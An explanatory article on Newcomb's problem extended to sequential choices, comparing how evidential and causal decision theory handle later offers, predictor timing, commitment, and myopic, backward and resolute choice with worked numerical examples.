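# Newcomb's problem with further choices after the first

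## Newcomb's problem and the theories that answer it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A reliable predictor predicts whether an agent will take one box or two, and fills one of the boxes according to that prediction. The agent then chooses. Two principles that both look like common sense recommend opposite choices. Philosophers have since added further stages in which the agent, after the first choice, can bet on the prediction, sell or exchange a box, take an extra one, or back out. Disputes about these longer versions mostly arise from differences in how each theory handles the single choice.

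### One choice, two formulas

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is rarely wrong.

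| | Opaque box full (one-boxing predicted) | Opaque box empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The columns are states: ways things may already be that the present choice does not cause. Write C for the agent's credence, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and V for the value of an outcome, here in dollars. The two main theories both multiply the value of each outcome by a credence and add up the results. They differ over which credence to use, as Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, makes plain by setting the formulas side by side:

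Evidential decision theory (EDT): value of act A = Σ C(S | A) × V(A & S)

Causal decision theory (CDT): value of act A = Σ C(S) × V(A & S)

The sum runs over the states S. C(S | A) is the credence you would have in S on learning that you do A, and C(S) is your current credence in S. So according to EDT, you should choose the act whose outcome you would expect to be best on learning that you perform it. According to CDT, you should choose the act with the best expected outcome when your credences about what you cannot cause are held fixed.

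Suppose the predictor has an accuracy of 0.99, whichever choice the agent makes. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works through the evidential sums:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favors one-boxing by a large margin, and would do so even with a far less accurate predictor. According to Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, EDT favors one-boxing if it raises the agent's credence in the million by more than 0.001 compared with two-boxing. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Gallow's version uses a predictor who is right only 60% of the time, and the conflict remains.

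Let c be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × c, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, prove that this gap is exactly $1,000 at any value of c. The predictor's accuracy therefore does not affect the comparison. At a credence of 1%, the figure used in the essay *Can you control the past?*, one box is worth $10,000 and two are worth $11,000.

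In its simple form, CDT's formula needs columns for states that the act cannot affect, such as the contents of the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* redraws the table with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states. With a fixed credence of 0.99 in the first, the causal formula seems to favour one box, by the same $990,000 to $11,000. But these states don't meet the requirement, because the agent's choice causally affects whether the prediction is right. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

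Some philosophers deny that EDT recommends taking one box. Ellery Eells argued that the predictor must have worked from the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can know by introspection. Once the agent takes these into account, its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so C(S | A) equals C(S) and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. But an agent may not know itself that well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, EDT and CDT can still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. The usual convention that EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two assumes an agent with this limited self-knowledge.

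### Dominance and wealth

The dominance argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on the agent's credences. If the opaque box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 either way. Slate adds an onlooker who can see into both boxes and who, whatever she sees, wants the agent to take them both. But the argument requires that the agent have no influence over the states. Spencer and Wells illustrate this with an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she would rather have kept the $10, so by naive dominance reasoning she shouldn't pay. This is absurd, because paying saves the windshield. Two-boxers therefore rely on causal dominance, the principle that an agent should reject an act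 if another does better in every state and she knows that she has no influence over which state obtains. This rules out taking only the opaque box, because the agent knows that she can't influence its contents, but it doesn't rule out paying the extortionist.

The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers usually leave with $1 million, while two-boxers usually leave with $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a hundred one-boxers can expect about $99 million in total, and a hundred two-boxers about $1.1 million. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version due to Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that one-boxing foreseeably does better, because it has the higher average return and everyone can see that it does, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. They conclude that the rational strategy is the one CDT rules out. Two-boxers accept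 the premise about average returns but reply that there was no million for them to take when they chose. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, regretfully called the exchange a standoff.

### Ratifiability, and why CDT is now a family

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best by causal reasoning once the agent is confident of performing it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea hoping to make EDT give the causal answer in Newcomb's problem. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines it precisely. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected value of act B, calculated with the credences the agent would have on learning that it does A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every available act B.

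If the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, an agent confident of taking one box has credence 0.99 that the opaque box is full. It values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so one-boxing fails the ratifiability test. An agent confident of taking both has credence 0.01 that the opaque box is full. It values taking one box at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000, so two-boxing passes and is the only ratifiable act in the problem.

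Other problems are less obliging. In a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must spend midnight in either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people well, will be waiting in whichever city he predicted. As soon as the man settles on one city he has reason to prefer the other, so neither choice is ratifiable. (If he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, letting the coin decide is.)

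Spencer and Wells use a similar case to attack CDT's formula directly. Two opaque boxes, A and B, hold $100 between them, and an envelope holds $40. The agent may take one of the three. A predictor trying to frustrate the agent has put the whole $100 in B if it predicted A, the whole $100 in A if it predicted B, and $50 in each if it predicted the envelope. Since the boxes always hold $100 between them, their causal expected values add up to $100, so at least one box has a causal expected value of $50 or more. CDT therefore never permits taking the envelope. But an agent who takes a box can expect to find it empty, and Spencer and Wells hold that a rational agent must take the $40. They then turn the case into a counterexample to causal dominance, although they still defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem on other grounds.

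Causal theorists have responded to such cases in different ways, and the differences are now large enough that "CDT" no longer names one theory. Lewis could claim in 1981 that the existing versions differed only in emphasis and formulation. Weatherson has doubts about whether that was true then and is sure that it isn't now. What the versions share, on his definition, is that when one act is better whatever the prediction was, they choose it. Hence they all take two boxes. They part company when the better act depends on the prediction. He uses a choice between Up and Down, with a highly accurate demon as predictor and these payoffs in units of value:

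| | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Up | 34 | 40 |
| Choose Down | 22 | 44 |

Neither act dominates. Both are ratifiable, since an agent confident of Up prefers Up (34 to 22) and an agent confident of Down prefers Down (44 to 40). Weatherson sorts the causal theories into four groups by their verdicts on cases like this one.

- Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson let EDT settle it. With an accurate demon the real comparison is between 34 for Up and 44 for Down, so the agent should choose Down.
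- Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett add up each row. Up totals 74 and Down totals 66, so the agent should choose Up. Equivalently, the agent asks how much each act beats its rival by when the demon has predicted that act. Up wins by 12 and Down by only 4.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either act.
- James Joyce makes the answer depend on where the agent starts, that is, on how likely it thinks it is to choose Up or Down when it begins to deliberate. With these payoffs Up has the higher causal expected value whenever the agent's credence that the demon predicted Up is above one quarter.

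So a claim about what CDT recommends must specify a version of CDT unless one act causally dominates. A later offer can easily turn a problem with a causally dominant act into one without.

Policy theories, a separate approach, evaluate a whole plan or decision procedure and then have the agent carry out its part at each stage. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes one branch, logical decision theories, under which an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. Because the prediction also depends on that output, the agent takes one box.

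### What the agent knows after choosing

Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, summarises the orthodox causal position. An act can give the agent information about things outside its control, such as the contents of the box, but the agent should not take that information into account when deciding whether to perform the act. Lewis called doing so "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be good news about matters the agent cannot affect.

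CDT ignores the correlation between an act and the state of the world only when the agent is choosing that act now. If the agent may perform the act later, CDT counts the correlation, just as EDT would. Gallow's review gives an example with two vials, one of them poisoned. An evil genius has poisoned whichever vial she predicted the agent would drink, and she is right 60% of the time. For a trivial fee, the agent can let a coin decide instead, and she cannot predict the coin. If the agent chooses between the left vial, the right vial and the coin all at once, deliberation on Joyce's version of CDT ends with the agent equally likely to drink either vial. Each vial then has a 50% chance of being poisoned, and the coin offers the same odds for a fee, so the agent should not pay. In a second version, the agent first decides whether to pay for the coin and picks a vial only after declining. When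 the agent makes the first decision, the pick is still in the future, so CDT counts its 60% chance of leading to poison and recommends paying. Gallow finds it hard to see why the two cases should come out differently, which is a fair complaint.

The same asymmetry appears when the agent looks back on a choice. In the simplest model Skyrms describes, the agent picks an act, performs it, and then updates its credences on having performed it. In a problem with several stages, an act that was an option in one decision becomes part of the state of the world for the next.

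A causal agent that starts with credence 0.5 that the opaque box is full values the two boxes together at $501,000 and takes both. Its choice is now ordinary evidence about what the box contains. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, the agent's credence that the box is full drops to 0.01, and it values the two boxes at only $11,000. If the problem stops there, the update makes no practical difference, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one at either credence. But if someone then makes the agent an offer that depends on what is in the sealed box, CDT requires the agent to assess the offer using the new credence of 0.01, although it required the agent to ignore the same evidence when making the first choice.

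## Step one: settle what was predicted and what the agent knows

The value of such an offer depends on details that a single-choice problem hardly needs to specify. With one choice, the prediction can only be about that choice, and the predictor has made it before the agent starts to deliberate. Once there is a second choice, a reader has to ask which of the two the predictor was predicting, and whether it was still gathering information when the agent made the first. Readers who answer these questions differently are solving different problems, even if they agree on every dollar amount.

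### Five questions

1. What did the predictor predict? It could be the agent's first choice, the boxes the agent ends up holding, or the whole plan, meaning what the agent would do at every stage, including stages it may never reach.
2. When did the predictor gather its information, and could the agent have influenced it before then?
3. Does the agent know in advance that a later offer is coming, and does the offer depend on its first choice?
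4. Does the agent learn anything between the stages, apart from what it has itself chosen?
5. Can the agent bind itself, so that the later choice is no longer open?

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem with one choice. One is that, given the act the agent performs, nothing it knows about itself should change how likely it thinks a correct prediction is. Neal shows how easily a story can break this condition, using a game-show scene from *The philosopher's paradox* (Hoefer, Viger and Viger 2019). An oracle who is right 99% of the time has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. As with the self-aware agent in Eells's argument, taking one box gives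 her no evidence that it contains the million, so EDT recommends taking both.

A similar gap arises if the agent can randomise. In Neal's example, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee the outcome of any particular randomisation. It predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, so it is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor predicted one box, so the million is there whichever way her randomisation turns out.

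By the time of a later offer, the agent has seen its own first choice and so knows more about itself. A description of a problem with several stages should therefore give the predictor's accuracy for each complete series of acts, or stipulate which acts provide no further evidence about the box's contents.

### A late offer of the second box

In a constructed example, the boxes hold the usual amounts and the predictor's accuracy is 0.99. An agent who takes both boxes at the start leaves with them. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the host offers the transparent box for free while the opaque box is still shut. The agent knows all this from the beginning.

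Suppose the predictor predicted only the first choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to start by taking that box alone. Suppose also that, given the first choice, the agent's response to the offer is no further evidence about the contents. An evidential agent who has taken the opaque box then has credence 0.99 that it is full. Declining the transparent box has an expected value of $990,000 and accepting it has an expected value of $991,000, so the agent accepts. At the start, the agent compares an expected $991,000 for taking one box and then the other with $11,000 for taking both at once. It therefore takes them one at a time, and usually leaves with $1,001,000.

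A causal agent would also accept the transparent box, and it can foresee this at the first stage. If c is its credence that the opaque box is full, both routes are worth $1,000,000 × c + $1,000. Two-boxing no longer has the $1,000 advantage that made it dominant, because the agent can collect the same $1,000 later. Under CDT, the agent is therefore indifferent between the two first choices.

Small changes break this indifference. If the agent's credence that the host will make the offer is s, taking one box is worth only $1,000,000 × c + $1,000 × s. At s = 0.999, the causal agent prefers taking both boxes at once by $1, and given that choice it can expect about $11,000. If the host promises to add $2 to the transparent box before offering it, the agent prefers taking one box. The offer affects the first choice because only agents who took one box receive it. If the host gave everyone an extra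 $1,000 after the first choice, taking both would still be $1,000 better, as it is without the offer.

In another version, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to finish with that box alone. The agent's response to the offer is now evidence of what was predicted, so EDT's expected values are the same as in the original problem: $990,000 for declining and $11,000 for accepting. EDT therefore recommends declining a free $1,000, while CDT recommends accepting it, by the usual dominance argument. A CDT agent who foresees this will finish with both boxes whatever it chooses first, so it is again indifferent at the first stage, but it now expects only $11,000.

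A prediction of the whole plan is different again, although the difference only shows if some stages might not occur. Let the host toss a fair coin to decide whether to make the offer, and let the predictor foresee the toss. These are the evidential values of three plans:

| The predictor filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to… | One box, decline any offer | One box, accept any offer | Both boxes at once |
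|---|---|---|---|
| start with the opaque box alone | $990,000 | $990,500 | $11,000 |
| finish with the opaque box alone | $990,000 | $500,500 | $11,000 |
| have a plan that never takes the transparent box | $990,000 | $10,500 | $11,000 |

An agent who would accept any offer still ends up with one box half the time, when the coin prevents the offer. A predictor that forecasts only what the agent finally holds rewards the agent then, while one that forecasts the agent's whole plan penalizes the agent for being willing to accept, even if the offer never comes.

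The table treats the agent's entire plan as evidence, which not every evidentialist would do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define two versions of EDT for problems with several stages. One updates only on the next act, and the other on everything the agent would do from now on. Their example is a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The agent may later meet a kitten, which it would choose not to pet because petting is a symptom. An agent that updates on its whole plan counts not petting as evidence that it is healthy, even before any kitten appears, so it skips the doctor. An agent that updates only on the next act pays for the visit. They find that the two ways of updating do not lead to different versions of CDT.

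### Surprise offers

If the agent doesn't expect the offer, the first choice is the ordinary Newcomb choice. A causal agent takes both boxes and never receives the offer. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, then learns that it can have the transparent one too.

Whether the agent should accept depends on whether the offer also surprised the predictor. If the predictor didn't know about the offer, the prediction can only have concerned the first choice, and accepting is worth an extra $1,000. Let r be the agent's credence that the predictor instead foresaw the offer and filled the box according to which boxes the agent would end up with. Declining is worth $990,000 in either case, while accepting is worth $991,000 × (1 − r) + $11,000 × r, so declining is better once r exceeds roughly 0.001. An evidential agent should therefore accept only if it is almost certain that the predictor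 overlooked the offer. A causal agent who had somehow ended up with one box would accept at any value of r.

An unexpected offer can also be evidence about what is in the opaque box. If the host makes the offer only when that box is empty, an agent who hears it learns that there is no million, and both theories recommend accepting the $1,000.

Opening the opaque box between the stages has the same effect. Neal mentions a variant by Gibbard and Harper in which the participant takes whatever the opaque box holds and only then decides about the transparent one. EDT then recommends taking the $1,000 even if the prediction was about final holdings, because the participant has already seen what the opaque box held. Neal adds that this variant isn't entirely coherent. No predictor could be right about a participant who takes the $1,000 if she finds a million and leaves it if she finds nothing.

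An argument that a theory leads to a sure loss also works only if the agent knows every offer in advance. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a principle that Arif Ahmed defends by analogy with the argument for two-boxing: an agent should not make a series of choices if it knows that some alternative series it can identify would leave it better off. Suppose a causal agent takes both boxes, then learns that the host was giving $5,000 to anyone who took only one. The agent is $4,000 poorer than it could have been, but it has not broken the principle, because it did not know about the $5,000 when it chose.

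### Burgess's two stages

The philosopher Simon Burgess's solution to Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor has gained the information it will use. Before that, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so the agent should commit itself to one-boxing. The agent no longer has that influence afterwards and should take both boxes.

Burgess draws the line at the point when the predictor gathers its information, which may be well before it fills the box. In Neal's set-up, the participant first passes through an examination room, and the predictor makes its prediction and fills the box after she leaves. If she changes her mind in the corridor, she is too late to affect what goes into the box, even if it is still empty. The line can also fall very close to the choice. According to Neal, Peter Slezak suggested a predictor that reads brain activity 350 to 400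 milliseconds before the agent is aware of having decided. Neal calls such a short interval ridiculous. With such a predictor, nearly all of the agent's deliberation would come early enough to influence the prediction, and one-boxing would be compatible with CDT.

Causal theorists can accept Burgess's advice for the earlier period, and an example from Everitt and colleagues shows how much that advice can be worth. The agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges it to pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Once it has signed, taking both is $1,000 worse than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds. If the prediction is still to come and will be 99% accurate, a causal agent expects $690,000 with the contract and $11,000 without it, so it signs. If the prediction has already been made, signing costs the agent $300,000 and the contents of the transparent box and gains it nothing,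 so it refuses. An evidential agent does not need the contract at either time, because it will take one box anyway.

The division does not resolve Newcomb's problem, though. The two theories already agree that an agent who can influence the prediction should do so. They disagree about the agent who comes to the boxes after the predictor has finished, and for that agent Burgess sides with the two-boxers. He argues that the evidence for one-boxing is hypothetical, because the agent would have it only if it took one box and doesn't have it while deliberating. But EDT values each act by exactly that hypothetical evidence, so distinguishing the two periods gives an evidentialist no reason to change her mind. The advice to commit early is also useless to anyone who first hears of the problem after the examination.

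It is also unclear what committing oneself involves, since a contract changes the payoffs and an intention does not. Burgess (2012) compares Newcomb's problem with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin is unpleasant but does no lasting harm, and you needn't drink it to be paid. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but after midnight you have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, it is hard to form the intention sincerely. A causal agent that tries to commit to one-boxing by resolve alone is in the same position, and a good predictor will notice. Burgess's advice therefore works only for agents who can bind themselves, or who can trust themselves to carry out a resolution after the reason for it has gone.

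Philosophers also disagree about whether leading to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves counts against a decision rule. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that it does not. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected. In the example of the late offer with final holdings predicted, a causal agent who could bind itself before the examination to decline the transparent box would expect $990,000, and one who could not would expect $11,000. If Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne are right, that difference doesn't count against CDT.

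Hoefer and colleagues challenge the clean break between the two periods. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball is hit. On their view, a rational person's intentions have to cohere over time, so the choice at the boxes belongs to a process already under way when the predictor made its prediction. The agent's psychology is then a common cause of the prediction and the choice, and they conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. Neal replies that people can reconsider an opinion and come to a quite different one. That seems right, but a common cause could also influence who reconsiders. The golf comparison is less convincing for a surprise offer, since the agent has no earlier decision about the offer to follow through on.

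In a problem with more than one prediction, each prediction needs its own dividing line between choices that can influence it and choices that come too late to do so. Suppose the predictor examines the agent again after the first choice to predict its response to the offer. The first choice can then influence the new prediction, though not the original one, and CDT has to count that influence among the choice's effects.

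### When the predictor may not have moved yet

Burgess's advice assumes that the agent knows whether the predictor has finished. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) describes an agent who doesn't know. About half the time, Predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses, as usual. Otherwise he waits to see what the agent takes, and puts in the million only if the agent takes the opaque box alone. A Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both Predictor and the agent, announces that either the agent will take both boxes and Predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take only the opaque box and Predictor has already moved.

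A simple evidential agent takes the opaque box and expects a million. A causal agent has more trouble, because each tentative decision gives it a reason to make the other one. If it expects to take both boxes, it should believe that Predictor is still waiting and that its choice will determine what goes into the opaque box, so it should take only the opaque box. If it expects to take only the opaque box, it should believe that Predictor has already moved and that the contents no longer depend on its choice, so it should take both.

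A small doubt about the order of moves is enough to change CDT's recommendation. Let p be the agent's credence that Predictor is still waiting. If he is, taking one box is better by $999,000, and if he isn't, taking both is better by $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore $1,000,000 × p − $1,000, which is positive whenever p is above 0.001. So Bostrom's circle depends on a Metapredictor that is almost never wrong, though Bostrom gives no figure for its accuracy. If it were right 99% of the time, an agent confident of taking one box would still have credence 0.01 that Predictor was waiting. One-boxing would then be better by $9,000, and the agent could settle on it.

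EDT is less sensitive than CDT to how a problem describes the order of events. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can assign the same probability to every act and every observation but differ over whether an uncertainty is about a hidden fact that is already settled or a chance event that hasn't happened yet. EDT gives the same recommendations in both models, but CDT's can change. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice of model to whoever writes the problem, and in 2015 they considered it an open question how to make that choice in general.

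The order of moves matters just as much in the late-offer example. Suppose the million depends on the agent's final holdings, and the predictor might be waiting to see how the agent responds. If it is waiting, declining the transparent box brings $1,000,000 and accepting it brings $1,000. A causal agent should therefore decline if its credence that the predictor is waiting is above one in a thousand, but accept if it is sure the predictor has finished.

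## Step two: solve the last choice first, then the first choice

Even when the story specifies what the predictor predicted, the agent has to decide how its later choice should affect its first. Three common procedures for this are myopic choice, backward reasoning and resolute choice. Agents with the same credences and decision theory can act differently if they use different procedures.

An example constructed for illustration shows how. The boxes hold the usual amounts. After the agent has taken one box or both, and before anyone opens the opaque box, a buyer offers a fixed price of $s for it. The agent knows from the start that the offer will come whatever it chooses. The predictor predicted only the first choice, with an accuracy of 0.99, and the agent's answer to the buyer is no further evidence about the contents. At a price of $500,000, the agent has four plans:

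| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, keep it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take one box, sell it | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both, keep both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both, sell the opaque one | $501,000 | $501,000 |

### Three procedures

A myopic agent chooses at each stage as if no later stage existed. Under CDT, it treats the first stage as an ordinary Newcomb problem and takes both boxes. Its credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.01, so it values the box at $10,000 and sells it. Under EDT, it takes only the opaque box, values it at $990,000 and keeps it.

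An agent that chooses myopically doesn't need to predict its own behavior, and an agent that doesn't know about the offer has to choose this way. But an agent that knows about the offer and still chooses myopically is ignoring useful information. Suppose the price is $995,000. A myopic evidential agent takes only the opaque box and then sells it, because the price is more than the box's expected value of $990,000. It would also have sold the box after taking both, and would have ended up with $1,000 more.

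Backward induction avoids this mistake. The agent works out its last choice first and treats it as a known consequence of the earlier ones. This is known as sophisticated choice. At $995,000 the agent foresees that it will sell in any case, so it takes both boxes. *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) describes backward induction as the generally prescribed way to choose a strategy from a decision tree. One of the principles it identifies behind the method is that a decision-maker should consider only future events and final consequences from her current position.

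*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends backward reasoning by arguing that an agent directly controls only its present act, so it should treat its future acts like someone else's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone, so the worse outcome is no criticism of either one's choice. Likewise, taking both boxes and keeping them pays $1,000 more than taking one and keeping it, whatever the opaque box holds, but an agent that knows it would sell after taking both can't bring about the better plan by taking both.

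In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni reaches a similar view from Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, according to which a person's selves at different times are no more a unified decision-maker than different people are. Although the earlier and later selves want the same money, their different credences about the box are enough to make them disagree about selling it.

A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even when a later stage, taken alone, favors something else. Suppose a causal agent starts with credence 0.6 that the opaque box is full. It values taking and keeping both boxes at $601,000, more than any other plan. After taking both, it values the opaque box at only $10,000, but if it is resolute, it still refuses to sell that box for $500,000. This example makes resolute choice look bad, but the agent could avoid the result by requiring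 its plan to be ratifiable, since the only plan that passes that test is taking both boxes and selling the opaque one. Resolute choice is attractive because it lets an agent carry out valuable plans that a backward reasoner couldn't trust itself to finish.

For EDT, resolute choice and backward reasoning lead to the same plan here, which is to take one box and keep it. This plan is worth $990,000, and after taking the box the agent still wants to keep it. The plan is also best under a policy theory, because the prediction depends on the procedure that produces the first choice.

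Real people seem to use all of these procedures. The economists Hey and Panaccione had participants make two successive decisions about allocating a sum of money, with a chance event in between. They found that most participants were resolute, a significant minority reasoned backward, and few were myopic or naive (a naive chooser makes a plan without foreseeing that she will abandon it). These findings don't settle how people ought to choose.

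### The backward procedure in symbols

Let a be a first act, b a later act and k a state. Let u(a, b, k) be the payoff if the agent does a and then b in state k. C(k) and C(k | a) are the credences from the single-choice formulas, as they stand before the first choice. If the predictor predicted only the first choice, and the agent learns nothing else between the stages, the procedure is:

1. For each a, find the later act b(a) that maximizes Σ C(k | a) × u(a, b, k).
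2. Put that act into the payoffs: W(a, k) = u(a, b(a), k).
3. Compare the first acts. CDT uses Σ C(k) × W(a, k), and EDT uses Σ C(k | a) × W(a, k).

The two theories agree about the first step, because by then the first act is ordinary evidence. They differ at the third step. A causal agent uses C(k | a) to predict what it will do later, but C(k) to work out what that behavior is worth now.

We can test whether the added option matters by comparing W with u₀(a, k), the payoff each first act a would have had in state k without the option. The difference W(a, k) − u₀(a, k) is what the option adds to a in state k, and it can be negative. The option reverses the recommendation if its expected addition to the originally losing act exceeds its expected addition to the winning act by more than the original gap in expected payoff.

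In the ordinary Newcomb problem, that margin is $1,000 in favor of two boxes under CDT and, at an accuracy of 0.99, $979,000 in favor of one box under EDT. A modest offer can therefore change CDT's recommendation, but only a much larger one can change EDT's. An offer that adds the same amount to every first act in every state changes neither recommendation.

### Why the sale reverses each theory

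At $500,000, an agent that has taken one box keeps it, and an agent that has taken both sells the opaque one. Only two rows of the earlier table remain:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box (and keep it) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both (and sell the opaque one) | $501,000 | $501,000 |

Taking both no longer dominates. If c is the causal agent's prior credence in a full box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × c and two-boxing is worth $501,000, so CDT favors one box when c is above 0.501. Both first choices are ratifiable, because an agent confident of making either one would stay with it. If the agent is confident of taking one box, one-boxing is worth $990,000, which is more than the $501,000 from two-boxing. If it is confident of taking both, one-boxing is worth $10,000, which is less.

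CDT's advice can change at a much lower price. Suppose c is 0.5. At $9,999, an agent that had two-boxed would refuse to sell, so the offer makes no difference and two-boxing is better by $1,000. At $10,001, it would sell. When the agent makes its first choice, two-boxing is then worth only $11,001 to it, while one-boxing is worth $500,000. The causal agent therefore takes one box to stop itself from later selling for about $10,000 something that it currently values at $500,000. At the first choice, it assigns a large negative value to having the option to sell after two-boxing.

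Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, attributes CDT's trouble with sequences of choices to this change of outlook. He argues that an agent who follows CDT can therefore be led into a guaranteed loss, and that CDT is wrong. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) replies that, on the assumptions behind such charges, every theory that meets two attractive postulates faces a similar problem.

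EDT changes its recommendation for a different reason. The evidential agent already values the opaque box at $990,000 if it takes one box and $10,000 if it takes both, and it expects to hold those values later. An agent that takes both boxes almost certainly has an empty opaque box, but the buyer lets it exchange that box for $s. Two-boxing is then worth s + $1,000, which is more than the $990,000 from one-boxing if s is above $989,000, so EDT recommends taking both. If s is above $990,000, the agent would sell after either first choice, so the contents of the box no longer affect its winnings and taking both earns $1,000 more.

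| Price of the opaque box | Later choice | EDT's first choice | CDT's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | Keep in either case | One box | Both |
| $10,000 to $989,000 | Keep after taking one, sell after taking both | One box | One box if c is above (s + 1,000) / 1,000,000 |
| $989,000 to $990,000 | Keep after taking one, sell after taking both | Both | Both |
| Above $990,000 | Sell in either case | Both | Both |

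The third row needs no condition on c. With an accuracy of 0.99 for either choice, a coherent agent's prior credence in a full box can't exceed 0.99, even if the agent is certain it will take one box.

In the second row, "CDT" again covers theories that disagree. At $500,000, theories that use EDT to break ties between ratifiable acts recommend taking one box. Those that add up the rows recommend taking both, which totals $1,002,000 against $1,000,000 for one box. Spencer and Fusco permit either. On Joyce's version, the recommendation depends on the agent's starting point. All of these theories recommend two-boxing in the ordinary problem, so their disagreement appears when the sale is added.

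### When the later choice is not settled

The procedure assumes that the agent can tell what it would do after each first act. Schwarz calls this assumption Future Determinacy in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* and thinks it often holds, because a rational agent can predict how a rational successor would choose. The assumption fails when two later acts are both permissible and the agent doesn't know which it would pick.

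In the sale, this happens at a price of exactly $10,000, where an agent that has taken both boxes is indifferent between keeping the opaque box and selling it. But at the start, with c at 0.5, taking both is worth $501,000 if the agent will keep the opaque box and only $11,000 if it will sell. One natural repair is to average over the later acts, weighting each by the agent's credence that it would perform it. Taking one box, worth $500,000, is then better if the agent gives itself more than about a 0.2% chance of selling, so the first choice can depend on how the agent expects to break the later tie.

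A similar difficulty arises if the predictor predicted b as well as a, because the later act is then also evidence about the state. EDT can handle this by using C(k | a, b) instead of C(k | a) in the first step. Under CDT, the agent's credence at the later stage depends on what it expects to do then, so the first step may have two answers or none.

Suppose the predictor filled the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and keep it, and that this prediction is 99% accurate. The price is still $500,000. After taking one box, a causal agent that expects to keep it thinks it is probably full and so prefers to keep it, while one that expects to sell it thinks it is probably empty and so prefers to sell. Both later acts are therefore ratifiable, and the first choice depends on which one the agent would choose. If the agent would keep the box, the CDT comparison between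 one-boxing and two-boxing is the same as before. If it would sell, taking one box brings $500,000 and taking both brings $501,000, whether or not the opaque box is full, so CDT recommends taking both. Under EDT, keeping is worth $990,000 and selling is worth $500,000, so EDT recommends taking one box and keeping it.

Suppose instead that the predictor filled the box only if it expected the agent to sell it. An agent confident of selling wants to keep the box, and an agent confident of keeping it wants to sell. The agent is in the same position as the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, and the causal theorist must say how the agent resolves this indecision before we can assign a value to W.

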